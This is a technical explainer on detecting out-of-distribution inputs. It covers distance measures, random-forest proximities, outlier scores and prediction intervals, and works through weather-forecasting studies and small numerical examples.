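# Detecting when a model is asked about a state unlike its training data: similarity signals, wider uncertainty and abstention

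## Inputs unlike the training data, and what a model can do about them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a trained model receives an input that differs from its training data in a way that may make its answer unreliable. A fitted model returns a value for whatever numbers go into it, so any warning has to come from a further calculation. This calculation usually produces an unfamiliarity score, which rises as an input resembles the training data less. Forecasters, map-makers, chemists, physicists and doctors use such scores to attach a warning to a prediction, widen its stated uncertainty or withhold it.

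Weather forecasting offers an unusually clear example because one research group controlled what the training data contained. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that uses the state of the global atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. For one version, they removed every training sample in which tropical sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 to 5. This version did about as well as the one trained on the full data, both on ordinary weather and on storms of Category 1 and 2.

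The researchers then made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, with each version of the network, using five separately trained copies and 51 slightly different starting states. With strong storms in the training data, almost all the forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. Without them, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and none had the pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days. A control version, which lost the same amount of training data but kept its strong storms, forecast Lee well, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

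Nothing in the output distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. A forecast for a quiet week and a forecast for Lee have the same format, variables and grid points. Forecasters often use the spread of many runs to measure uncertainty, but here all 255 runs predicted a storm that was far too weak. Sun and colleagues say that early-warning signals of such a failure would be valuable.

FourCastNet is no longer a leading model, and systems that have strong storms in their training data do better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a newer model, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm position than the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though FGN still underestimated peak winds. Neither finding shows how a model performs when its training data contain no storms of a given kind.

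### Changed inputs and changed relationships

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y, P(X, Y), is the product of P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, gives the standard terms for a change in either factor. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept shift, or a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

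Suppose a model predicts a city's electricity demand from the temperature. A run of hot days is covariate shift. If households buy air conditioners, the relationship between temperature and demand changes, and the same temperature brings higher demand.

Covariate shift can be harmless. A summer with many days at 33 °C changes the mix of inputs, but the model can still draw on its training data if they include plenty of such days. Extrapolation begins where the training data stop, for instance at 45 °C when the hottest day on record reached 36 °C. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the training distribution is compatible with any value of P(Y|X) outside the region where training inputs can occur. Whether the relationship "has changed" at 45 °C is therefore not a well-defined question, and covariate shift cannot be clearly separated from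 concept shift there. The paper proposes pairing new inputs with nearby training inputs, by a least-cost matching of the two distributions, and comparing outcomes across the pairs. Extrapolation requires an assumption from outside the training data, such as a physical law or a belief that demand rises smoothly.

A score computed from inputs alone cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. If two cities have identical temperatures but only one has bought air conditioners, a score based on temperature and the training data will be the same in both, so no threshold on it can tell them apart. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a formal example in which two variables keep the same normal distribution while their relation to the outcome changes, and only labelled data, meaning new cases with known outcomes, can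 reveal the change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives the general result that knowing the whole training distribution and the whole distribution of new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless assumptions about the shift determine the new P(Y|X).

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changed relationships were the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes their frequency to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both inputs and outcome. Whether a shift counts as a changed relationship therefore depends partly on which variables were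 recorded. In the electricity example, the missing variable is the number of air conditioners. If the city had recorded it, the change would have appeared in the inputs, where a score could have caught it.

### How a random forest works

Several unfamiliarity scores are computed from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable. To grow a tree for electricity demand, the training algorithm finds the question that best separates high-demand days from low-demand days, such as "is the temperature above 26 °C?", and splits the days into two groups by their answers. It then splits each group again in the same way until the groups are small. The final groups are called leaves. Answering the questions for a new day leads to one leaf, and the tree predicts the average demand of the training days in that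 leaf. If the leaf holds five days with demands of 41, 43, 44, 46 and 46 units, the tree predicts 44.

Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, describe a leaf of a decision tree as a box in the space of inputs, bounded by conditions such as "variable 1 is above 3 and variable 5 is below 1". Two cases in the same leaf meet the same conditions. Proximity measures how alike two cases are by the share of trees in which they end in the same leaf.

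A single deep tree picks up chance patterns in its training data. The forest reduces this by giving each tree its own bootstrap sample. The algorithm draws n cases at random from the n training cases, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others never. The chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is reasonably large. At each split the algorithm also considers only a random subset of the variables, which keeps one strong variable from shaping every tree in the same way. The forest returns the mean of the trees' predictions for a numerical outcome and the class that most trees choose for a categorical one.

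The cases missing from a tree's bootstrap sample are that tree's out-of-bag cases. In a forest of 500 trees, each training case is out of bag for about 184 trees, and the average of their predictions is a prediction from trees that were not trained on that case. Comparing it with the true outcome gives the out-of-bag error. This method takes little computation and gives an out-of-sample error for every training case without setting data aside.

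Out-of-bag errors measure accuracy only on familiar inputs, because the out-of-bag cases come from the same dataset as the rest. If a 45 °C day is hotter than any in that dataset, each tree still sorts it into a leaf and predicts the average outcome for some of the hottest days in the data.

### Two ways to measure distance

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new input to the closest training case, or the average distance to the closest few. The variables first need a common scale, or the one with the widest numerical range will dominate the distance. The usual choice is to standardise each variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

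Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the variables. With μ for the vector of means and Σ for the covariance matrix, it is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

For two standardised variables a and b with correlation r this reduces to

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the temperatures of two neighbouring towns are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. On one day, both towns are two standard deviations warmer than average, which gives the point (2, 2). On another, one town is two standard deviations warmer than average and the other is two standard deviations colder, which gives (2, −2). Each town's temperature is equally ordinary on both days, so both days pass a check of each town against its own record. Both points are also the same straight-line distance from the centre, 2.83.

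- For (2, 2), D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1.
- For (2, −2), D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9.

The data form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where the two towns' values are equal. The standard deviation is √1.9, about 1.38, along the cloud and √0.1, about 0.32, across it. A distance of 2.83 units is therefore about 2 standard deviations along the cloud but about 9 across it. The point (2, −2) is an extrapolation even though each variable is within its range. With dozens of variables, such combinations are easy to miss by eye.

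Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as a single cluster around one centre. If the data consist of summer days and winter days with nothing between, the centre falls in the gap, and a mild spring day there scores close to zero although no training case resembles it. For classifiers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common fix, which is to give each class its own centre and measure the distance to the nearest one. Nearest-neighbour distance would flag the spring day as unfamiliar, but a single stray training case makes everything near it look familiar, and variables irrelevant to the outcome count as much as relevant ones.

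### Flagging, widening and abstaining

The usual rule is to flag any new input that scores above the 95th percentile of the training scores. If the two towns' temperatures follow a joint normal distribution, the 95th percentile of D is about 2.45, so the rule flags the day at (2, −2) but not the day at (2, 2). To make the training scores comparable with new ones, the calculation must leave out the case being scored. Otherwise each training case's nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero. In a random forest, this means scoring each training case with only its out-of-bag trees, which were trained without it.

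The rule is designed to flag about 5% of familiar inputs, which determines only the false alarm rate. How many OOD inputs it catches depends on where they lie, which nobody knows when setting the threshold.

Flagging an input keeps the prediction and adds a warning, which helps only if the reader can act on it. The model can instead report a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability, and widen it as the dissimilarity score rises. One way to choose the width is conformal prediction, which sets intervals from the errors on held-out cases. The system can also abstain, either by withholding the prediction or by handing the case to a person or a fallback method.

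Abstention helps only when the fallback does better than the model on the cases it receives. A physics-based model, which many people would choose as the fallback for unprecedented weather, can do worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examines heat in 2022 that broke the local record of 1979–2017. Between 39 and 45% of those records lay above every member of the European centre's physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext2. An operator who sent record heat to the uncorrected ensemble would therefore have missed more of it than one who kept WeatherNext2's forecast. Statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%.

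### An unusual input and a wrong prediction

Detecting unusual inputs and detecting wrong predictions are different goals, and much confusion in this field comes from testing a method on one and trusting it for the other. Testing the first requires knowing where each input came from, while testing the second requires knowing the outcomes.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) gathered readings from 2018 and 2020 that broke the records of the training period, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. The errors of three AI models grew almost linearly with the margin by which a reading broke the record. Wessel and colleagues dispute the comparison with the physics-based model. Networks trained to minimise squared error output the average of the possible outcomes, so they underpredict extremes partly because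 their forecast is an average. This weakens the case that these networks cannot extrapolate, but the error is the same for someone acting on the single number. The objection does not apply to the experiment with the missing storms, because that experiment compares versions of one network trained with the same objective.

Models can also predict well on unusual inputs. Zhang and colleagues mention that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well, although it was unprecedented there, possibly because similar extremes had occurred elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in a single ocean basin from the training data, the network still had some skill on Category 5 storms in that basin because it had learned from storms in the others. Lu and Ishwaran reserve the term "functionally OOD" for inputs where the relation between input and outcome differs in regions the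 model relies on, which excludes inputs that only have an odd value in an irrelevant variable.

Predictions can also be wrong for familiar inputs, when the outcome is partly chance or the case is ambiguous. Uncertainty about the label is a poor measure of whether an input resembles the training data. A classifier may be unsure whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog, even though the photograph may be typical of the training set. Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a network trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate dogs from cats.

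### Measuring how well a signal works

To test a score for detecting unusual inputs, researchers compute it on a mix of familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and see how well it separates them. The ROC curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

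AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so it can make a detector look better than it is in use. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. This looks excellent on the ROC curve, but the detector raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are genuine. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is under 2%, and its recall, the share of OOD inputs caught, is 90%. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between the two. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test, so results from tests with different shares are not comparable.

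The natural test of whether an unfamiliarity score detects wrong predictions is to reject the most unfamiliar cases, a few more at a time, and measure accuracy on the rest. If 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, rejecting 200 at random leaves accuracy at about 90%. If the 200 most unfamiliar cases contain 60 of the errors, rejecting them raises accuracy on the other 800 to 95%. A score can have a high AUROC and still not improve accuracy as more cases are rejected, if the inputs it flags are unusual in ways that do not affect the outcome.

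Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. A set of 90% intervals should have coverage near 90%, but this average can hide poor coverage on unfamiliar cases. If 95% of cases are familiar and their intervals cover 93% of outcomes, while intervals for the unfamiliar 5% cover only 33%, overall coverage is still 90%. An evaluator therefore has to compute coverage separately for the unfamiliar cases, and also report the width of the intervals, because intervals can have perfect coverage and still be too wide to be useful.

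## Random-forest proximity and the extrapolation it misses

The proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they end in the same leaf. The measure comes from Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, and Adele Cutler, who wrote the original software with him. Anyone with a trained forest can calculate it with little extra computation, for new inputs as well as training cases, by sending both cases down every tree and comparing the leaves.

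### Three versions of proximity

Let sₜ(i, j) equal 1 if cases i and j share a leaf in tree t, and 0 if they do not. In a forest of T trees, Breiman and Cutler's proximity is

prox(i, j) = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ(i, j).

Two days that share a leaf in 150 of 500 trees have a proximity of 0.3. A simple unfamiliarity score for a new input is 1 minus its highest proximity to any training case.

This formula treats trees that trained on a case the same as trees that did not, which biases the proximities between training cases. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) explain in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* that classification trees usually keep splitting until each leaf holds a single class, so two cases of different classes can never share a leaf in a tree that trained on both. Their proximity is therefore too low, and the classes look better separated than they are. On a set of 208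 sonar readings, the forest misclassified about 16% of out-of-bag cases, yet a map drawn from the original proximities showed the two classes almost cleanly separated.

The out-of-bag version uses only the trees that trained on neither case. With oₜ(i) equal to 1 if case i is out of bag for tree t, and 0 otherwise, it is

prox-OOB(i, j) = Σₜ oₜ(i) oₜ(j) sₜ(i, j) / Σₜ oₜ(i) oₜ(j).

This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because both cases of a given pair are out of bag in only about 14% of trees, or 68 in 500. The randomForest package for R uses this version. Rhodes and colleagues suspect that some published studies used this version inadvertently, since none of those that used the package mentions it.

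Their own version, RF-GAP, is a weight that training case j receives in the prediction for case i. It uses Sᵢ, the set of trees for which i is out of bag, and looks at the training cases each of those trees did train on. Let cₜ(j) be the number of times case j appears in tree t's bootstrap sample, and mₜ(i) the total number of draws in the leaf that i reaches, with repeats. In the notation of Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, slightly simplified, the weight is

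w(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σₜ cₜ(j) sₜ(i, j) / mₜ(i),

where the sum runs over the trees in Sᵢ. A new input appears in no bootstrap sample, so every tree counts as out of bag for it.

Dividing by mₜ(i) gives sharing a small leaf more weight than sharing a large one, whereas the original proximity weights both equally. For example, a case drawn once into a leaf of 5 gets 1/5 from that tree, while a case drawn once into a leaf of 50 gets 1/50.

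### Why the weights reproduce the prediction

A regression tree predicts the mean outcome of the draws in the leaf, which is Σⱼ cₜ(j) sₜ(i, j) yⱼ / mₜ(i). The forest averages these predictions over the trees in Sᵢ. Both steps are weighted sums of training outcomes, so the order of summation does not matter, and collecting everything that multiplies a given yⱼ leaves exactly w(i, j):

ŷ(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) yⱼ.

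For a training case this is the out-of-bag prediction, and for a new input it is the forest's ordinary prediction. In classification, a vote with these weights matches the forest's vote if every leaf holds a single class.

Rhodes and colleagues checked the result on 19 datasets and found only small discrepancies, which came from ties that the forest breaks at random. The other versions of proximity failed the same check. On a diabetes dataset, the forest's out-of-bag error was 24.3%. Training error was within 0.2 percentage points of that when predictions were weighted by RF-GAP, but 14.8 points away when they were weighted by the original proximity.

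The weights are never negative and add up to 1 for every input. A forest's prediction therefore always lies between the smallest and largest outcomes in its training data, so a forest trained only on demands of up to 46 units cannot predict 60. Because the total weight is always 1, it cannot reveal whether an input is unlike the training data. The weights do show which training cases contribute to a prediction, so a person can look them up. Applying the same weights to training errors can also produce a prediction interval.

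### Similarity learned from the outcome

The training algorithm picks the cuts that best predict the outcome, so variables that help with prediction receive more cuts, and differences in them separate cases more often. In a forest for electricity demand, a day at 10 °C and a day at 30 °C rarely share a leaf, while two days with the same temperature and different lottery numbers often do. Proximity is therefore a supervised similarity, meaning it is learned from a prediction task. Unlike nearest-neighbour distance, it depends little on irrelevant variables. It also doesn't require variables to share a common scale, because a cut uses only the order of a variable's values.

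Proximities learned from the outcome can miss a change in the input that did not matter during training. If no household in the training data owned an air conditioner, the number of air conditioners is always 0 and no tree can split on it. A city with 100,000 air conditioners then gets the same proximities as an otherwise identical city with none, although checking the variable's range would catch the change. Harvey, Rosaler and colleagues (2025) mention the limiting case in *Explainable Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Random Forest*: if the outcome is unrelated to every variable, proximities learned from it can be completely uninformative.

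### Breiman's outlier measure

Breiman and Cutler also turned proximities into an outlier score for training cases. For a case i in a class of N cases, the raw score is

raw(i) = N / Σⱼ prox(i, j)²,

where the sum runs over the other cases in the class. The software then subtracts the median raw score of the class and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the raw scores from their own median. For a numerical outcome, all cases form one class.

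Suppose a typical case in a class of 100 has a proximity of 0.3 to 20 others and almost 0 to the rest. Its squared proximities sum to 1.8, and its raw score is about 56. A more isolated case, with a proximity of only 0.1 to the 20 cases closest to it in the class, has a sum of 0.2 and a raw score of 500. If the median absolute deviation is 20, the isolated case's standardised score is (500 − 56)/20, or about 22. Cases with a standardised score above 10 are usually considered outliers. *rfOutliers function*, software documentation by Alao and Robnik-Sikonja, attributes this rule of thumb to Breiman's 2001 paper.

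Squaring the proximities gives the most similar cases most of the influence on the sum. One case in the same class at a proximity of 0.9 contributes as much as 81 cases at 0.1, so two odd cases that resemble each other can make each other harder to detect. Rhodes and colleagues saw this in their plots, where the score was less clear when two or three points lay far from the rest of their class but close together.

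The cutoff of 10 has no stated false alarm rate. The raw score is a reciprocal, so a small drop in already low proximities raises it sharply, and how often familiar cases pass 10 depends on the dataset and the software. Rhodes and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, which a few extreme cases can inflate, and the same case then scores lower. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of out-of-bag training scores is easier to interpret. To score a new input, whose class is unknown, one can use the class that the forest predicts or treat all the training data as one class.

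The evidence for the score is mostly visual. When Rhodes and colleagues ranked handwritten digits by an RF-GAP version of it, some of the seven most outlying digits were hard for a person to read. They left a numerical comparison with non-tree outlier detectors for later work.

### Proximities for large datasets

Proximities had a reputation for being slow, because a table of all pairs grows with the square of the number of cases. For a million cases, the table has a trillion entries and takes up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. In a forest with small leaves, most of those entries are zero. Aumon and colleagues avoid computing them by representing each case as a list with one entry for every leaf in the forest, of which at most one per tree is non-zero. Multiplying these lists computes proximities only for pairs that share a leaf in at least one tree. On a million cases from a particle-physics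 dataset, the exact RF-GAP calculation took under a minute and used less than 16 gigabytes of memory, not counting the time to train the forest. The saving shrinks when trees are shallow and leaves are large.

Flagging a single new input takes far less, since it needs only the proximities between that input and the training data. *RFX-Fuse* (Kuchar, 2026), a preprint about a new version of Breiman and Cutler's software, describes an index that lists the training cases in every leaf. The program sends the new input down each tree once, looks up the cases in the leaf it reaches, and counts which cases appear most often across the trees. With 500 trees and 5 cases per leaf, that is 2,500 entries to count, however large the training set. Kuchar notes that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, never implemented proximities, which may explain why many forest users have never looked at them.

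The work by Aumon and colleagues also shows how much the different versions have in common. Nearly all of them fit the form

P(x, x′) = Σₜ uₜ(x) vₜ(x′) sₜ(x, x′),

and differ only in the weights u and v. The out-of-bag version falls just outside it, because its denominator depends on the pair, but it too counts shared leaves. In the standard versions, the weights for a new input depend at most on the leaves it reaches. If two inputs reach the same leaf in every tree, all of these measures give them identical values.

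### Two inputs that no tree can tell apart

Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the outcome equals the input. The forest has three trees, each with a single split, at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. For simplicity, every tree trains on all five cases, with no bootstrap. The new inputs are 5.2, just beyond the data, and 500, far beyond it. Both are above every split, so both go to the upper leaf of every tree.

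| Cut | Training cases in the upper leaf | Prediction for 5.2 | Prediction for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The RF-GAP weights follow from the table. Case 5 gets 1/3 from the first tree, 1/2 from the second and 1 from the third, which average to 11/18. Case 4 gets (1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 5/18, and case 3 gets (1/3)/3 = 2/18. The weighted prediction is (11 × 5 + 5 × 4 + 2 × 3)/18 = 4.5, which is also the mean of the three trees' predictions. If the outcome keeps following the input, the error is 0.7 for the first query and 495.5 for the second.

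The proximities are just as uninformative. Both queries share a leaf with case 5 in all three trees, so their highest proximity is 1, the maximum, and an unfamiliarity score of 1 minus that value is 0. Training case 3, in the middle of the data, shares a leaf with its closest neighbours in only two of the three trees, so 500 scores as more familiar than case 3.

More strangely, Breiman's measure gives case 5 a higher outlier score than 500. The forest treats 500 as another copy of case 5, so the sum of 500's squared proximities is 1 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 14/9, and its standardised score is −1. The sum for case 5 leaves out its proximity to itself, so it is only 5/9, and case 5 scores about 22, far above the cutoff of 10. Five cases are too few for a stable median deviation, but the order of the two scores does not depend on that deviation.

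This happens because a leaf at the edge of the data has no outer boundary. Training algorithms place cuts between training values, because a cut beyond the largest value would not separate any training points. Inputs that differ only in one variable therefore reach the same leaves if their values are all above the highest cut on that variable. More or deeper trees cannot help, because their cuts also lie within the range of the data. The spread of the trees' predictions does not help either, because it runs from 4 to 5 for both queries.

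Nearest-neighbour distance distinguishes the two values in this example, because 5.2 is 0.2 from the closest training case and 500 is 495 away. A random forest uses only the order of values, so it doesn't need variables to share a common scale, but for the same reason it can't measure the size of the gap. Lu and Ishwaran's method, outPro, instead measures unfamiliarity in the variables that matter to the prediction.

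### A strange combination of ordinary values

Proximity can do better when each value is ordinary and only the combination is new. Suppose that in the training data two neighbouring towns are either both cold, with demand at 60 units, or both hot, with demand at 40. A single split on either town's temperature separates the two groups perfectly, so each tree stops after one split. If each split considers one town chosen at random, about half the trees split on the first town's temperature and half on the second's.

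Suppose that on a new day the first town is cold and the second is hot. Trees that split on the first town place the day with the cold days, and trees that split on the second place it with the hot days, so its proximity to every training day is about one half. An ordinary cold day shares a leaf with the other cold days in every tree, so its highest proximity is 1. The drop from 1 to one half is a usable warning, and one is needed here because the forest predicts 50 units, a demand that occurred on no training day.

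The contrast is less clear in a real forest. Trees keep splitting until leaves are small, so even a familiar day shares a leaf with any one training day in only some of the trees. A highest proximity of one half could therefore be normal, and we can tell whether a value is low only by comparing it with the out-of-bag scores of training days.

The warning also depends on different trees using different variables. If every split can use either town's temperature and the first town's predicts demand slightly better, most trees will split on the first. The mixed day then joins the cold days in nearly every tree, and its highest proximity rises back towards 1. Even when trees do use different variables, a day when the second town's temperature is recorded as 500 °C gets the same score as a day when it is just hot.

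Checking each variable against its training range catches the 500 but misses the mixed day, the opposite of what proximity does. The check takes almost no computation and should be used alongside proximities whenever a forest is applied to new data.

Isolation Forest, a popular outlier detector, cuts the data at random and treats cases that are isolated after few cuts as outliers, which favours extreme values. Kuchar compared it with Breiman's measure on a dataset of films, and the two methods agreed on 2,239 of 4,724 flagged films, or 47%. Kuchar interprets the difference as Isolation Forest finding extreme individual values while Breiman's measure finds unusual combinations. The comparison has no list of true outliers, so it shows that the methods differ but not which flags are right. Isolation Forest also places its cuts inside the range of its training data, so it cannot distinguish 5.2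 from 500 either.

### Forests trained to find where the data stop

An ordinary random forest places its splits where the outcome changes, which may not be near the edge of the training data. One fix is to generate synthetic cases and train a forest to distinguish them from the real ones. To do this well, the trees have to split around the regions that the real data occupy.

Breiman and Cutler made the synthetic cases by shuffling each variable separately. In the example with two towns, shuffling produces many days with one town cold and the other hot, so the forest has to learn that real days are never like this. According to Breiman and Cutler's guidance, as quoted by Kuchar, an out-of-bag error of 40% or more implies that the variables look nearly independent, which leaves the forest little to learn. Because shuffling preserves each variable's own distribution, the method can miss a case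 that is odd in one variable unrelated to the others.

Harvey and colleagues' method, RFuni, draws the synthetic cases uniformly from the box between the smallest and largest real value of every variable. Its trees respond to any variable whose real values are not spread evenly, even if that variable doesn't depend on the others. The distance between two cases is the reciprocal of their RF-GAP weight, averaged over both directions. A case's score is its median distance to the most central half of the dataset, which consists of the cases with the lowest median distance to all others.

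In a simulation with a two-dimensional bell-shaped cloud of points, RFuni moved the outer points further out and the inner points closer together. The researchers also tested it on 26 datasets from ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection, using five random samples of 1,000 cases from each. Its median rank was 3 among 15 detectors, and it did significantly better than half of them, at a lenient 10% level after correction for multiple comparisons. In a control, the same scoring rule applied to ordinary straight-line distances did only about as well as a forest with random cuts. This supports the researchers' explanation, since it shows that the gain came from the distances RFuni had learned.

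Harvey and colleagues removed nine of ADBench's 47 datasets, then dropped those with fewer than 1,000 cases. Their reason for removing the nine was often sound. For example, one dataset of handwritten digits labels every zero as an anomaly, although zeros are expected in such data. Still, the removals mean that the ranking applies to anomalies of the kind they consider genuine.

RFuni improves detection in gaps within the range of the training data, but not outside that range. In the example with two towns, the corner for "first cold, second hot" contains only synthetic cases. Trees can separate this corner from the real data, so a new day that lands there shares leaves with few or no real days. But the synthetic cases never exceed the largest real value, so trees have no cases to separate beyond it, and 5.2 and 500 still reach the same leaves.

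Drawing the synthetic cases from a larger box would let trees place a cut just outside the data. Both queries could then fall among synthetic cases and be flagged, though the forest still couldn't distinguish the nearer query from the farther one. This approach gets harder as variables are added. If the box is twice as wide in each of 10 variables, only one synthetic case in 1,024 falls inside the original box, so the trees are trained on few examples of the gaps between real cases.

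The benchmark also differs from the problem a deployed model faces. The anomalies in ADBench are already in the dataset when RFuni trains. If one of them has the value 500, the box stretches to 500 and trees can split between it and the rest. A new input arrives after training, so it can't stretch the box. Half of the RFuni distance is also undefined for it, because a case that was in no bootstrap sample has no weight in the prediction for any other case. The results are therefore good evidence for using RFuni to clean a dataset, but much weaker evidence for using it to screen new inputs. The similarity is also no longer supervised, because the forest no longer trains on the outcome. A variable affects the similarity if its values are unevenly spread, even if it is irrelevant to the prediction.

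### Judging a whole batch of inputs

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the fact that inputs far from the training data land in the same leaves as one another. Their method, TOOD, trains a forest on labelled data and records which leaf each new input reaches in each tree. The distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach different leaves, which is 1 minus Breiman and Cutler's proximity. TOOD scores each input by its average distance to the rest of the batch, without comparing it to the training data. A low score indicates an out-of-distribution input.

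The reasoning is that familiar inputs fall on both sides of most cuts and spread across many leaves, while OOD inputs tend to fall on the same side. In the forest with cuts at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a familiar batch of 1, 3 and 5 has an average distance of 2/3. A batch of 5.2, 90 and 500 has an average distance of 0, because all three inputs reach the same leaf in every tree. This low average is a sign that the batch is OOD, even though none of the three inputs showed any sign of it individually.

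The published results are strong. With one tabular dataset as training data and other datasets or random noise as OOD inputs, AUROC was between 0.97 and 1. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, as training data, TOOD averaged 0.94 over six OOD image sets, against 0.89 for the best neural-network method compared. When the OOD set was a second collection of handwritten digits, AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing, as expected for digits very similar to the training data.

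A familiar batch can also score low if it lacks variety. Five ordinary days at the same temperature reach the same leaves, so their average distance is 0, the same as for the batch of absurd inputs. The new batch therefore has to be as varied as the training data, or be compared with equally narrow batches of training cases.

Mixed batches are a more serious problem. In a batch of 1, 3 and 500, the average distances are 2/3, 1/2 and 5/6 respectively. The input at 500 has the highest score, so the rule treats it as the most familiar. The tests include no mixed batches, since each batch comes entirely from one dataset. Methods that score one photograph at a time cannot use the other photographs in the batch, so the comparison on CIFAR-100 favours TOOD. The method suits a case such as a new hospital whose patients all arrive together, but not a stream of requests in which one in a thousand is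 strange.

Shen and colleagues also give a theorem that every pair of new inputs has distance 0 if the smallest convex regions around the training data and the new data do not overlap. This is too strong as stated. If trees split on both temperature and hour of the day, and every reading in a new batch is hotter than any in the training data, the two regions do not overlap, but cuts on the hour still separate morning readings from evening ones. If each tree has one cut per variable, and the batch holds two morning and two evening readings, each reading differs from two of the other three, so the average distance is 2/3. Four familiar readings, one in each leaf, would have an average of 1. The average distance is still lower for the new batch, but the drop is much smaller than the theorem implies.

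It also fades as the number of variables grows. For data spread evenly over a box, they derive an expected distance of 1 − s²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and s is how far the new data have shifted in every variable, as a fraction of the box's width. With a shift of half the width, the expected distance is 0.75 for one variable but 0.999 for five, while the distance for familiar data is close to 1 in both cases. In their simulations with up to 100 variables, familiar and OOD inputs also became indistinguishable. They therefore compress each image to a smaller set of features before training the forest.

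TOOD detected OOD inputs about as well when the training labels were randomly shuffled, although the forest could no longer classify well. The trees still keep splitting to separate neighbouring cases with different random labels, and TOOD only needs the fine partition of the space that this produces. TOOD's success is therefore not evidence that similarity learned from the outcome helps to detect OOD inputs.

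## Widening prediction intervals for unfamiliar inputs

A prediction interval works as a warning if it gets wider where the model is more likely to be wrong. For a random forest, the interval can be built from the training outcomes that the forest averages to make its prediction, or from its out-of-bag errors. Both work well for familiar inputs, but neither keeps widening the interval as a query moves farther from the training data. To keep widening it, a forecaster has to assume something about the region without data. The alternative is to decline to answer there.

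### Intervals from the outcomes in the leaves

A forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. A quantile regression forest, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, uses weights of the same kind to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes for an input x:

F̂(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) 1{yᵢ ≤ y}.

The term 1{yᵢ ≤ y} equals 1 if the outcome of training case i is at most y, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total weight of all training outcomes up to y. A 90% interval runs from the value where this total reaches 5% to the value where it reaches 95%. If, for a new day, ten training days with demands of 40, 41, ..., 49 units each have a weight of 0.1, the interval runs from 40 to 49. Another day with the same predicted mean, 44.5, gets a narrower interval if its weight is split equally between days with demands of 44 and 45.

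In the original method, every training case in a leaf gets the same weight. In *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities*, Li, Rosaler and colleagues (2024) replaced these weights with proximities. They used the method to predict a range for the trading volume of corporate bonds, with 675,861 records from December 2023 to April 2024. They report that it estimates the distribution better than the original method and takes much less computation than traditional quantile regression, which usually needs a separate model for each percentile. Their formula works directly with RF-GAP weights, which add up to 1. Breiman and Cutler's proximities need rescaling first, because they add up to the average number of training cases in a leaf.

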